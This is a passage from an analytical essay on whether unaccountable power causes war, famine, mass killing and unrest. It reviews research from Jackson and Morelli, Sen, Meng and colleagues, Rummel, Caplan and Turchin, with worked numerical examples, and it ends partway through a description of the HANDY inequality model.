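Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, define a country's political bias as the share of the gains from war that goes to its main decision-maker, divided by the share of the country's wealth that this person has at risk. A bias of 1 means that the leader weighs gains and losses as the country would. A dictator who controls a tenth of the national wealth but would keep three-tenths of the spoils has a bias of 3. The bias can fall below 1, for example when an elected leader would lose office after a defeat.

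In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10 per cent of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. A country that attacks can expect, as a whole, to gain 20 and lose 30. Its leader multiplies the gain by the bias, so a leader with a bias above 1.5 wants war unless the other side pays for peace. An unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid fighting, which is just enough to satisfy an opponent with a bias of 3. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

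Jackson and Morelli also prove that two countries with unbiased leaders never fight, provided they can make payments to each other and the one that receives a payment can commit to peace. This is the most precise link between unaccountable rule and war, but it depends on leaders being unbiased, which elections do not guarantee. In their example, when the rival country has an unbiased leader, citizens gain 10 by choosing a leader with a bias of 3, because that leader can extort a payment. Voters may therefore have sound selfish reasons to want a belligerent leader, but if both countries choose one, they go to war.

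### Dictators, democracies and empires

If leaders' incentives matter, dictatorships should behave differently depending on who can punish the ruler. The political scientist Jessica Weeks tested this in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She classified authoritarian governments by whether an elite could hold the leader to account and whether that elite was civilian or military. She compared how often each type started militarised disputes, meaning threats or uses of force against another state, between 1946 and 1999. Governments in which civilian elites could restrain the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Personalist dictators, whom nobody could restrain, started more disputes, as did military juntas.

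The result for personalist dictators supports Kemp's emphasis on "unchecked". Juntas fit his argument less well, because fellow officers can remove a junta's leader but tend to favour force themselves. A check on power apparently prevents war only if those who exercise it have something to lose from fighting. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of absolute power from the kind of person who wins it, and Weeks herself argues that such regimes tend to select leaders who are inclined to use force.

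Governments that are only partly accountable to their public may be more aggressive than those that are not accountable at all. *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011) presents a model in which leaders of both full and limited democracies risk losing power if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat. Leaders of full democracies also risk losing it if the public sees them as warmongers. In the paper's data from 1816 to 2000, limited democracies were more aggressive than either full democracies or dictatorships.

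War between full democracies is very rare. Political scientists call this the democratic peace and have attributed it to shared norms, the need for public consent and, more recently, a lack of bias. The pattern applies only between democracies, which have often fought other kinds of states. Critics accept most of the pattern but doubt that democracy explains it. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in *Polities and Peace* (1995) that the effect appeared only after 1945, when most democracies had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke found that the effect disappeared once he accounted for economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign policy interests.

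In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that an overlooked factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the association between democracy and peace. That makes a single hidden cause implausible, though several causes that accompany democracy could still contribute to it. The evidence is most limited for great powers, because few pairs of them have been democratic at the same time, and most of those pairs were allies.

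The link from economic inequality to war is more speculative. In 1902 the English economist J. A. Hobson argued that the rich in unequal countries had more savings than they could profitably invest at home, so they invested abroad and pressed their governments to protect their assets with soldiers. Lenin and Rosa Luxemburg developed related theories, and Lenin argued that competition for empire led to World War I.

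Thomas Hauner, Branko Milanovic and Suresh Naidu examined each step of this argument in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism* (2017). They found that inequality was at historic highs in the advanced countries that went to war in 1914. Wealthier people held more of their assets abroad, where returns were higher even after allowing for risk, and colonial control made those assets safer. More unequal countries had more foreign assets relative to the size of their economies, and countries with more foreign assets mobilised more soldiers.

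Each step in Hobson's argument therefore has some support, but the steps are correlations, so the evidence for the whole argument is weaker than the evidence for each step. A country might build a large navy to protect its foreign investments, or it might build one for other reasons and invest abroad because it already has one. The study also measures military mobilisation rather than war itself. A stronger test would compare equally unequal countries with and without empires to see whether those without were less likely to fight, but for 1914 there are too few countries to give a confident answer.

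### Whether large wars are becoming rarer

No war on the scale of the world wars has occurred since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker presented this as part of a long decline in violence, which he attributed partly to democracy, trade and changed attitudes. If he is right, societies have found ways to reduce the risk of such wars without ending the rivalry between states.

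Very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them may be due to luck. If such wars occurred at random about once every fifty years, the chance of going eighty years without one would be about 20 per cent. Aaron Clauset made a much more careful version of this calculation in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the period since 1945 was consistent with an unchanging risk, and that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data could show that the risk had changed.

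Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) studied two thousand years of conflicts and found that the distribution of war deaths has a very heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous wars account for much of the total. An average over quiet decades is therefore a poor measure of the risk. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured separately how often states start conflicts and how deadly those conflicts become. By his measure, states used force less often after the Cold War, but the rate had not been falling before then. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

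These results do not show that Pinker is wrong. If the risk had halved in 1945, the same data would probably be too sparse to reveal it. poppinfresh leans towards an unchanging risk but gives each view at least a 30 per cent probability, which seems reasonable. Since the statistics are weak, the case for a real decline must rest mainly on evidence about its supposed causes, such as the democratic peace.

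The Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts reached the program's threshold for a war, 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year. Organised violence of all kinds killed around 244,600 people, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends* for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), used the same program's data but gave a total of more than 255,000.

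None of the eight conflicts was a direct war between two of the countries poppinfresh counts as great powers (the United States, China, India and Russia). The increase from two to eight is too small and too recent to establish a trend. But PRIO lists renewed violence between India and Pakistan among the eight, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The number of conflicts or deaths in one year is a poor measure of how close such a conflict came to becoming far worse.

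### Rivalry as a root cause

Rivalry between great powers is a better candidate for a root cause than war, which is an event that the rivalry produces. Without this rivalry, a nuclear famine would be much less likely, because states would have little reason to keep thousands of warheads ready for use against one another. Rivalry also contributes to several kinds of catastrophe through direct killing, hunger and the development of new weapons, and it can influence competition between AI developers. Its effect on cooperation is harder to establish, since governments can fail to agree on pandemics or emissions for reasons unrelated to war.

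Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union drove the growth of their arsenals, and the arsenals then gave each government a new reason to fear the other, so cause ran in both directions. Rivals can disarm a long way. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by tens of thousands of warheads since its peak in about 1986, and the total has not grown back. But rivals have kept thousands of warheads, and some countries, including China, are now enlarging their arsenals, which suggests that disarmament is hard to complete while rivalry continues. France and Germany, by contrast, ended their rivalry after 1945 and no longer plan for war with each other.

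It is less clear that this root cause is concentrated power within states. The main alternative is anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. Fearon's commitment problem arises between two rational states with no internal politics, so replacing dictators with elected governments would not remove it. Jackson and Morelli likewise found in their own theory that if a country can accept a payment and attack anyway, two countries with unbiased leaders may still fight, depending on how strongly wealth affects the chance of victory. If the richer country is certain to win, for instance, it may take its neighbour's payment and then invade for the rest.

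Anarchy, like human psychology, is present everywhere, however, so it cannot explain why some disputes end in war and others do not. Fearon concedes this and looks instead to conditions that vary, such as how fast power shifts and how large the losses from fighting would be relative to the prize. The bias of leaders also varies. A reasonable reading is that anarchy makes war possible and that unaccountable leaders are one of several things that make it likely. If so, democratic government everywhere would reduce the danger of war but not end it.

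The best evidence on how much accountable government would reduce the danger of war between great powers would come from cases in which one power was overtaking another. Around 1900 Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, whereas in 1914 Germany's leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growth. Neither the Kaiser nor the Tsar had to face voters, which fits the view that unaccountable rule makes war more likely. But Germany and Russia also shared a long land border, while an ocean separated Britain from the United States, and Britain had more threatening rivals closer to home.

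## Oppressive government and mass death

Governments at peace have caused as many deaths among their own people as the largest wars have among soldiers. Famine is the fairest test of whether unaccountable rule was to blame, because droughts and failed harvests strike countries of every kind, and historians can compare how their governments responded.

### Why democracies seldom have famines

The Indian economist Amartya Sen observed in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In *Insurance Against Famine* (1998), he wrote that famines had occurred in ancient kingdoms, tribal communities, colonies and modern dictatorships.

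His explanation starts from the premise that famines are easy to prevent. The victims are mostly poor people who can no longer afford food, so a government can save them by giving them paid work. India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, had severe droughts or similar disasters but no famine. If poor countries can prevent famines, we need to explain why some governments don't.

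Part of the answer is that officials in a dictatorship have reasons to hide failure from their superiors, so even a ruler who wants to help may not know that people are starving. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen wrote that at the height of China's famine its leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Independent newspapers would have reported the shortage.

The rest is incentive. Newspapers and opposition parties make hunger embarrassing for a government, and elections let voters remove it. A simple inequality, which is not Sen's own, shows how these premises depend on one another. A ruler who cares only about staying in office will prevent a famine if

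i × r × v > c.

Here i is the chance that the public learns of the hunger in time, r is the chance that an informed public will remove a ruler who does nothing, v is the value of office to the ruler, and c is the cost of relief. Because the terms on the left are multiplied together, a free press gives a ruler little incentive to provide relief where nobody can remove the ruler, and elections give little incentive where nobody hears about the deaths. If relief is cheap, even a modest risk of losing office should be enough to make the ruler act.

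The same reasoning explains why democracy does less to prevent ordinary malnutrition, which rarely makes headlines or brings down a government. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused.

Critics have proposed several exceptions to Sen's rule. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) cites the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar as one. Officials reported 2,353 deaths from starvation, although the true number is uncertain. Sen's defenders can reply that this was not a "substantial" famine, but they should choose a threshold before looking at the cases. Otherwise they could dismiss any famine in a democracy as too small to count.

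The 1988 famine in southern Sudan is harder to dismiss as a counterexample to Sen's claim. Civil war and raiding caused the famine, which killed perhaps 250,000 people under the elected government of Sadiq al-Mahdi. But the war had prevented voting in many southern constituencies, so the government did not depend on the victims' votes. This suggests a narrower version of Sen's claim, that elections protect the people who can take part in them.

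Some disputes are about which countries qualify as democracies. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe met the conditions that matter for Sen's theory. It argued that newspapers would still have reported a famine, even though the authorities harassed journalists, and that Mugabe could not have kept ruling against the people's will. In 2008, he came second in the first round of a presidential election and kept his office after a campaign of violence against the opposition. A country can evidently appear to meet Sen's conditions even when its voters cannot remove its ruler.

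Democracy probably helped to end famines in India, but comparing their dates before and after independence is not enough to establish how much. Sen wrote that famines disappeared suddenly once India had a multiparty democracy and a free press. However, India had gone more than thirty years without a major famine before the one in Bengal in 1943, and railways and food aid also helped to prevent famines.

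### China's famine of 1959–61

The deadliest famine in history killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in China. The demographer Ansley Coale gave the lower estimate and the historian Frank Dikötter the higher one, while Judith Banister estimated 30 million. They disagree partly about the sources and partly about how many people would have died without the famine.

The famine took place during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The state had taken control of farming, banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving away. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, and when the grain there ran out they had almost nothing else to eat.

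Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the famine cannot be fully explained by the causes most accounts give, a poor harvest in 1959 and a government that took too much of it. Production per person fell by about 15 per cent that year, but the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the government had taken its share. They estimated that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy childhood growth. If the countryside had shared its food equally, the government would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest to cause mass starvation, three to four times the reported proportion.

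The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the regions that produced more food per person. Officials had exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap, so Meng and colleagues re-estimated production from weather, land and other data that nobody was known to have manipulated. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors from each birth year in 511 counties, and found the same pattern.

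Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's grain quota in advance, using harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from productive regions. In a simplified example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a normal harvest four years in five and sets quotas that would give each of the three about 134 tons on average. In a bad year, production falls by a fifth in both regions, but the quotas stay the same.

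| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota, taken or received | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest totals 336 tons, enough for everyone, yet people starve in region A, which grows the most. The harvest falls by one-fifth in both regions, so A loses 50 tons and B only 34, but the government lowers neither quota. If it had adjusted the quotas after the harvest, each place could have had 112 tons.

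Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Their figure combines the effects of taking too much grain and sending relief too late, because the data cannot separate the two. Other causes could explain some of the remaining deaths, including the radicalism of provincial leaders, which James Kung and Shuo Chen estimated caused about 16 per cent.

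Some of the government's slowness had little to do with dictatorship. China was vast and poor, war had wrecked its transport, and many villages had no telecommunications. Fixed quotas also solved the problem of false reports from local officials, who might understate harvests to keep grain or overstate them to win promotion.

Unaccountable rule made the government even slower to respond to the famine. A purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who might have forecast the harvest correctly. Mao cut the meetings of the small committee that made the main decisions from twice a week to six times a year. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the government took the grain anyway. It did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by importing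 food and sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, which used up 30 million tons of reserves.

These findings fit Sen's argument, but the study cannot test it because it compares regions under one dictatorship. It cannot show what an elected government would have done with the same harvest and quotas, or separate the effects of dictatorship from those of central planning. The same difficulty applies to the Soviet famine of 1932–33, when Ukraine also retained enough grain on average to prevent mass starvation and the most productive regions again suffered badly.

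China's later history counts against the idea that the regime would keep producing catastrophes of this size. The Communist Party stayed in power but reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and China had no more famines. The party's Cultural Revolution killed perhaps 1 to 2 million people from 1966 to 1976, far fewer than the famine, and Meng and colleagues found no abnormal rise in overall mortality. A change of policy was apparently enough to end the main cause of mass death, without any change in who could remove the government.

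### Deliberate killing

In *Death by Government* (1994), the American political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, either intentionally or through reckless disregard for life. He called such killing "democide" and excluded deaths in battle. He attributed about 138 million of the deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies, and concluded that governments with more power kill more people.

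Rummel collected published estimates, many of them poor, and chose a figure between the extremes. This tends to produce totals that are too high, because a careless guess can exceed the truth by any amount but cannot fall below zero. If three writers estimate a death toll at 1, 2 and 12 million, the middle of the range is 6.5 million, although two of the three put it at 2 million or less. Tomislav Dulić found in 2004 that Rummel's numbers for Yugoslavia under Tito were much too high. Most historians who have worked in the Soviet archives since 1991 also reach totals far below Rummel's 62 million for the Soviet Union.

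His definition also gave him a lot of freedom. Rummel at first left out China's famine because he thought Mao had not intended it, but he later changed his mind and included it. He also raised his estimate of deaths under colonial rule to 50 million. His total for the century rose to 262 million.

These faults cast more doubt on the totals than on the ranking. Half the totalitarian figure would still be more than thirty times the figure for democracies. The colonial deaths are a bigger problem. Several colonial powers had elected governments at home, so the contrast between democracies and other governments depends partly on whether we count deaths among the people those democracies ruled abroad.

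Benjamin Valentino, another American political scientist, argued instead that leaders choose mass killing when they think it is the best way to achieve an important goal, such as collectivising farmland, removing an ethnic group or defeating guerrillas. His book *Final Solutions* (2004) defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Most dictators never commit mass killing, so the form of government is a poor guide to where it will happen.

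Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay tested part of this theory on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing was more common in guerrilla wars than in other wars. It was especially likely when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the government, which fits the idea that armies kill civilians to deprive guerrillas of food and shelter.

Valentino's theory explains leaders' motives well, but leaders also need the means to carry out mass killing. He found that a small group can do so without much public support if it controls the armed forces and meets little resistance. Critics of unchecked power believe something similar, but the two views differ on prevention. If leaders' aims matter most, outsiders should watch for leaders with radical plans or guerrilla enemies. If checks on power matter most, outsiders should worry about any government that nobody can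 restrain.

In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the American economist Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. He argues that most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. If he is right, making a dictator feel more secure would not necessarily make him less dangerous.

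### The ruler or the office

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020) put more weight on rulers' personalities, arguing that dictators such as Hitler and Stalin caused some of the worst atrocities in history partly because they had high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits often seek power. In FJehn's summary, Althaus and Baumann propose that societies learn to detect such people and keep them out of power, much as high-security biological laboratories screen their staff.

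Changes of ruler give some support to this view. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Chinese life became more normal under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death. Communist parties still ruled both countries without competitive elections, which suggests that the individual ruler mattered a great deal.

How much a ruler's character matters depends on how much power his office gives him. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The economy rarely causes such deaths, so a change in growth afterwards is likely to be an effect of losing the leader. They found such effects in autocracies, particularly where the leader had faced few constraints, but not in democracies. The study measured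 economic growth rather than mass killing, but it suggests that a ruler's character has large effects mainly when nobody can overrule him.

How people win power also affects who gets it. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* argues that revolutionary dictatorships are the worst because revolutions favour bloodthirsty risk-takers with firm beliefs, and that conditions then remain bleak until the founding generation dies. Removing one cruel leader may therefore do little if the system tends to bring another to power.

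Althaus and Baumann's remedy, personality screening, has the same weakness. A laboratory can refuse to hire a dangerous applicant because the applicant has no power over it, but nobody can make a sitting dictator take a personality test. Screening would work best in countries that already have strong checks on power, or inside a ruling party before one member dominates it. Mass death also doesn't require cruelty. In China, officials who feared their superiors and leaders who would not believe bad news were enough to turn a poor harvest into a famine.

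### Mass death without a dictator

Britain was a democracy when famine killed some 2 to 3 million people in Bengal in 1943. Japan had conquered Burma and cut off its rice exports, wartime spending had raised food prices, and rural labourers could no longer afford to eat. India's colonial government was slow to act, and the cabinet in London was reluctant to divert ships to bring grain.

Unlike the British, Bengalis could not vote out the British government. Bengal had its own elected ministry with limited powers, but most adults could not vote for that either. Publicity still helped to bring about relief, though only after many people had died. In August 1943 Ian Stephens, the editor of *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the starving. ThePrint quotes Sen's judgement that officials could not have thought as they did under a democratic system with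 public criticism and parliamentary pressure.

Sen's rule excludes the Bengal famine because India was not independent. The exclusion follows from his theory, which requires the people who may starve to have some power over the people who decide, so it is more than a convenient exception. Bengal is much stronger evidence against the simpler claim that democracies do not cause mass death, because Britain was a democracy and ruled India.

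The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder to reconcile with the view that accountability prevents atrocities. They killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945, most of them civilians. Only a few members of Congress knew about the bomb project, which fits Kemp's complaint about secretive power. But 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll that August, so voters would probably have agreed if the president had asked them first.

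The bombings were not an isolated lapse. American aircraft had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. Alexander Downes found in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that democracies were at least as likely as other states to attack civilians in long wars of attrition. One reason may be that voters want to win while losing as few of their own soldiers as possible. Elections can therefore protect a country's own citizens while leaving foreigners exposed, or even putting them in greater danger.

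People also die in large numbers where no government is strong enough to oppress them. After Somalia's state collapsed in 1991, militias fought over food supplies, and a famine killed perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 people. Kemp argues that Somalis were better off a decade later, but these deaths came in the first two years. The International Rescue Committee estimated that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger, although critics think the true figure may be less than half that.

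Dictators had ruled Somalia and the Congo for decades, and they left behind hollow institutions and many enemies. It is reasonable to give them part of the blame, but the immediate problem in both countries was that nobody could stop the men with guns. Any remedy would have required an authority with more force than those men had, because checks on a government don't protect people if the government can't protect them from others.

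### Whether a tyranny could last

Every totalitarian state so far has either collapsed, softened or existed for less than a century. In his Econlib post, Caplan asked whether this was inherent in such states or just luck. If it was luck, future rulers could learn from the failures, and totalitarianism would be one of the most important global risks.

Military defeat ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years. In the Soviet Union and China, milder leaders came to power after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan sees a dilemma for such regimes. To last, a regime must hand power to people who share its founder's zeal. But if it has freer rivals, it must also let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their beliefs.

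Some invented numbers illustrate why he considers succession so important. If each ruler lasts 25 years, a regime must get through 39 successions to survive for a thousand years. If each new leader has a 30 per cent chance of being a reformer, the regime has about a one in a million chance of avoiding one every time. If technology extended lives so that each ruler reigned for 250 years, there would be only three successions, and the chance would be about one in three. If lifespans stayed ordinary but the regime chose heirs so carefully that only 1 per cent were reformers, the chance would be about two in three. Longer lives and better tests of loyalty could therefore stop succession from ending such a regime, as could AI that enforced a dead founder's wishes.

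An oppressive world government could last longer than a national one because it would have no foreign armies to defeat it, no neighbours whose success it might imitate and no rivals to keep up with. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk, notes that a lasting regime would also have to eliminate internal resistance.

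Caplan may overrate the effect of outside examples. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice since 1994 and has remained totalitarian beside a rich, democratic South Korea. Caplan's later view seems less certain. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, which discusses George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, expresses doubt that meeting foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system and suggests that its leaders are merely paranoid. The two positions are compatible if foreign ideas matter when they reach the next leader but not when they reach ordinary citizens. But then a regime could protect itself by controlling the upbringing of a few heirs, and would not need to rule the world.

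Uniting the world might also give a tyrant new problems. A reader of Caplan's post replied that a world despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Large empires have often split when generals or provinces turned against the centre, and a world state would have more of both than any empire in history.

In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. That is about 0.5 per cent per century if the risk is constant. He acknowledged that the number involved guesswork. The historical record can do little to improve it, because there have been few totalitarian states and no world government. The argument about how such a regime could survive is more useful than the estimate.

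The outside examples in Caplan's argument depend on some countries remaining free. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They work for V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that uses thousands of experts to rate political systems. By their count, 6 billion people, or 74 per cent of the world's population, live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

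Much of that increase is due to India. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, reports that the number of people in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. If V-Dem still counted India as a democracy, the share of people in autocracies would be about 57 per cent.

The label also covers very different governments. About 2.3 billion people live in closed autocracies such as China and North Korea. Another 3.8 billion live in countries such as India and Pakistan, which hold multiparty elections that V-Dem considers not free or fair enough to count as democratic. These governments can still lose office, so the incentive that Sen described may survive there in a weaker form. The decline in press freedom threatens that incentive more directly. Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression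 had worsened substantially in 44 countries since 2015. Government censorship of the media was the most common problem.

The 92 autocracies are separate states, some of them rivals, rather than the world government that Caplan fears, so their rulers can still lose wars or fall behind. But the number of democracies that could offer those rulers' successors a different example has fallen since its peak of 95 in 2016.

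## Inequality, unrest and civil war

Concentrated wealth could lead to catastrophe by turning people in the same country against each other. Economists usually measure inequality between individuals with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. Political scientists who study civil war also compare ethnic or regional groups, and call the differences between them horizontal inequality.

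A country can have a lot of inequality between individuals and none between ethnic groups. In two hypothetical countries, half the people earn 1 unit and half earn 3, so both have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. In the first, each of two ethnic groups has equal numbers of rich and poor. In the second, everyone in one group is poor and everyone in the other is rich. Anyone who wants to organise the poor in the second country can draw on a common language, existing networks and a shared grievance.

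A group can be rich without having anyone in the cabinet or the army command, and a group whose leaders run the country can be mostly poor.

### Falling wages, surplus elites and state debt

The best-known theory linking inequality to unrest is structural-demographic theory. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it in 1991 to explain early modern revolutions, and Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, developed it further. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compare revolutions to earthquakes because in both, pressure builds slowly and somewhat predictably until an unpredictable trigger releases it.

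The pressure starts when wages grow more slowly than the economy. Workers become poorer relative to everyone else, and young workers in cities are the easiest to mobilise. Employers gain what workers lose, so more people become rich. The number of people who expect high office then outgrows the number of offices, and the elite splits into rival camps. Meanwhile the state runs up debts and loses the public's trust, which leaves it less able to cope with either problem.

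Turchin's stress index multiplies these pressures together:

political stress = mass mobilisation × elite mobilisation × state distress.

Mass mobilisation is output per person divided by the typical wage, multiplied by the share of people who live in cities and by the share in their twenties. Elite mobilisation is the number of elite members per government job, divided by their average income relative to output per person. State distress is the national debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

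Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages fall by a fifth while population and total output stay the same, so that workers' share of output falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The elite's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but its numbers grow by half, so each member is a fifth poorer. Over the same years, debt rises from 60 to 90 per cent of output, and distrust spreads from 40 to 60 per cent of the public.

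| Component | What changed | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation | Wages fell by a fifth | × 1.25 |
| Elite mobilisation | Half as many elites again, each a fifth poorer | × 1.88 |
| State distress | Debt and distrust each rose by half | × 2.25 |

The index rises to 5.3 times its old level, although none of the quantities behind it changed by more than half. Much of that rise comes from multiplying the index's three components. If Turchin had averaged them instead, the same changes would have raised the index by about 80 per cent.

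The theory supports the claim about concentrated power less than it first seems to. Turchin and Korotayev consider competition within the elite the most important cause of instability, and they argue that higher living standards don't end it while there are still too many elites. The danger therefore grows as more people gain the means to compete for power. A small, united elite could rule a very poor population for a long time with a low score on this stress index.

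### The forecast for 2020

In February 2010 Turchin wrote in the journal *Nature* that the United States and western Europe were likely to become more unstable over the next decade. Violent unrest in the main Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so his forecast went against the trend. Turchin and Korotayev later checked it against an archive that counts riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain after 2010, and increased similarly in France, Italy and Spain.

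Turchin deserves some credit for getting the direction right when many people expected the opposite. His correct forecast is weaker evidence for his index, because he had also identified a separate cycle of about fifty years in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which gave him a second reason to expect trouble around 2020. Unrest in the five countries also rose at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media. Turchin and Korotayev accept that countries so closely connected are not independent cases.

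The increase also came mostly from peaceful protests. In the United States, demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, and the archive counts any protest of at least 100 people. The theory is meant to explain revolutions and civil wars, and none of the five countries had either.

Historical cases provide more of the dramatic outcomes. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied with the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and judge that the data support it well. But a list of crises doesn't show how often the same pressures built up without a crisis. If stress was high before all twenty crises and also during 200 quiet periods, high stress would precede a crisis only one time in eleven. Britain in the 1830s and 1840s is therefore one of the most useful cases on the list, because the Chartist movement organised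 mass petitions for the vote and no revolution followed.

Daniel Hoyer, a historian who works with Turchin, and his colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on famous cases. *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (2024) compares 168 crises from many regions and periods. Their consequences, such as civil war, loss of population or the fall of a ruler, varied widely and had little correlation with one another. Structural pressure may therefore make trouble more likely without much affecting how bad it gets. The sample includes only crises, so it still lacks quiet periods for comparison.

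The other common complaint is about measurement. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed 127 works in the field Turchin founded, which uses mathematical models to study history. They found an imbalance between applications of structural-demographic theory and genuine tests of it. Turchin was an author of about a third of the works. They also cite critics such as Lempert, who doubts that researchers can define the main variables consistently enough to support their conclusions.

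Missing records can bias results as well as add noise. In 2019 several of the field's leading researchers used their shared databank, Seshat, to argue in *Nature* that complex societies arose before belief in moralising gods. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had treated these gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. Correcting this reversed the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. The paper did not study instability, but records of how many elites an ancient society had, and what they earned, probably have similar gaps.

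### A model in which inequality destroys a society

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a model in which inequality can end a society without any rebellion. They started from the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predator and nature as the prey. They added a store of wealth and divided people into commoners, who do all the productive work, and elites, who live off the commoners' work.

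| Quantity | Yearly change in words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners (x_C) | Births minus deaths | β_C x_C − α_C x_C |
| Elites (x_E) | Births minus deaths | β_E x_E − α_E x_E |
| Nature (y) | Regrowth minus what commoners extract | γy(λ − y) − δx_C y |
| Wealth (w) | What commoners extract minus what both classes consume | δx_C y − C_C − C_E |

The birth and death rates are β and α. Nature regrows at a rate set by γ, up to a maximum size λ, and δ sets how much each worker extracts. While wealth is plentiful, each commoner consumes a subsistence wage s, so the x_C commoners together consume C_C = s x_C. Each member of the elite consumes κ times as much, so the x_E elites together consume C_E = κ s x_E.

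If 100 commoners each consume a subsistence ration of 1 unit and 5 elites each consume 10 times as much (κ = 10), the commoners consume 100 units in total and the elites 50. The elites make up less than 5 per cent of the population but account for a third of consumption.

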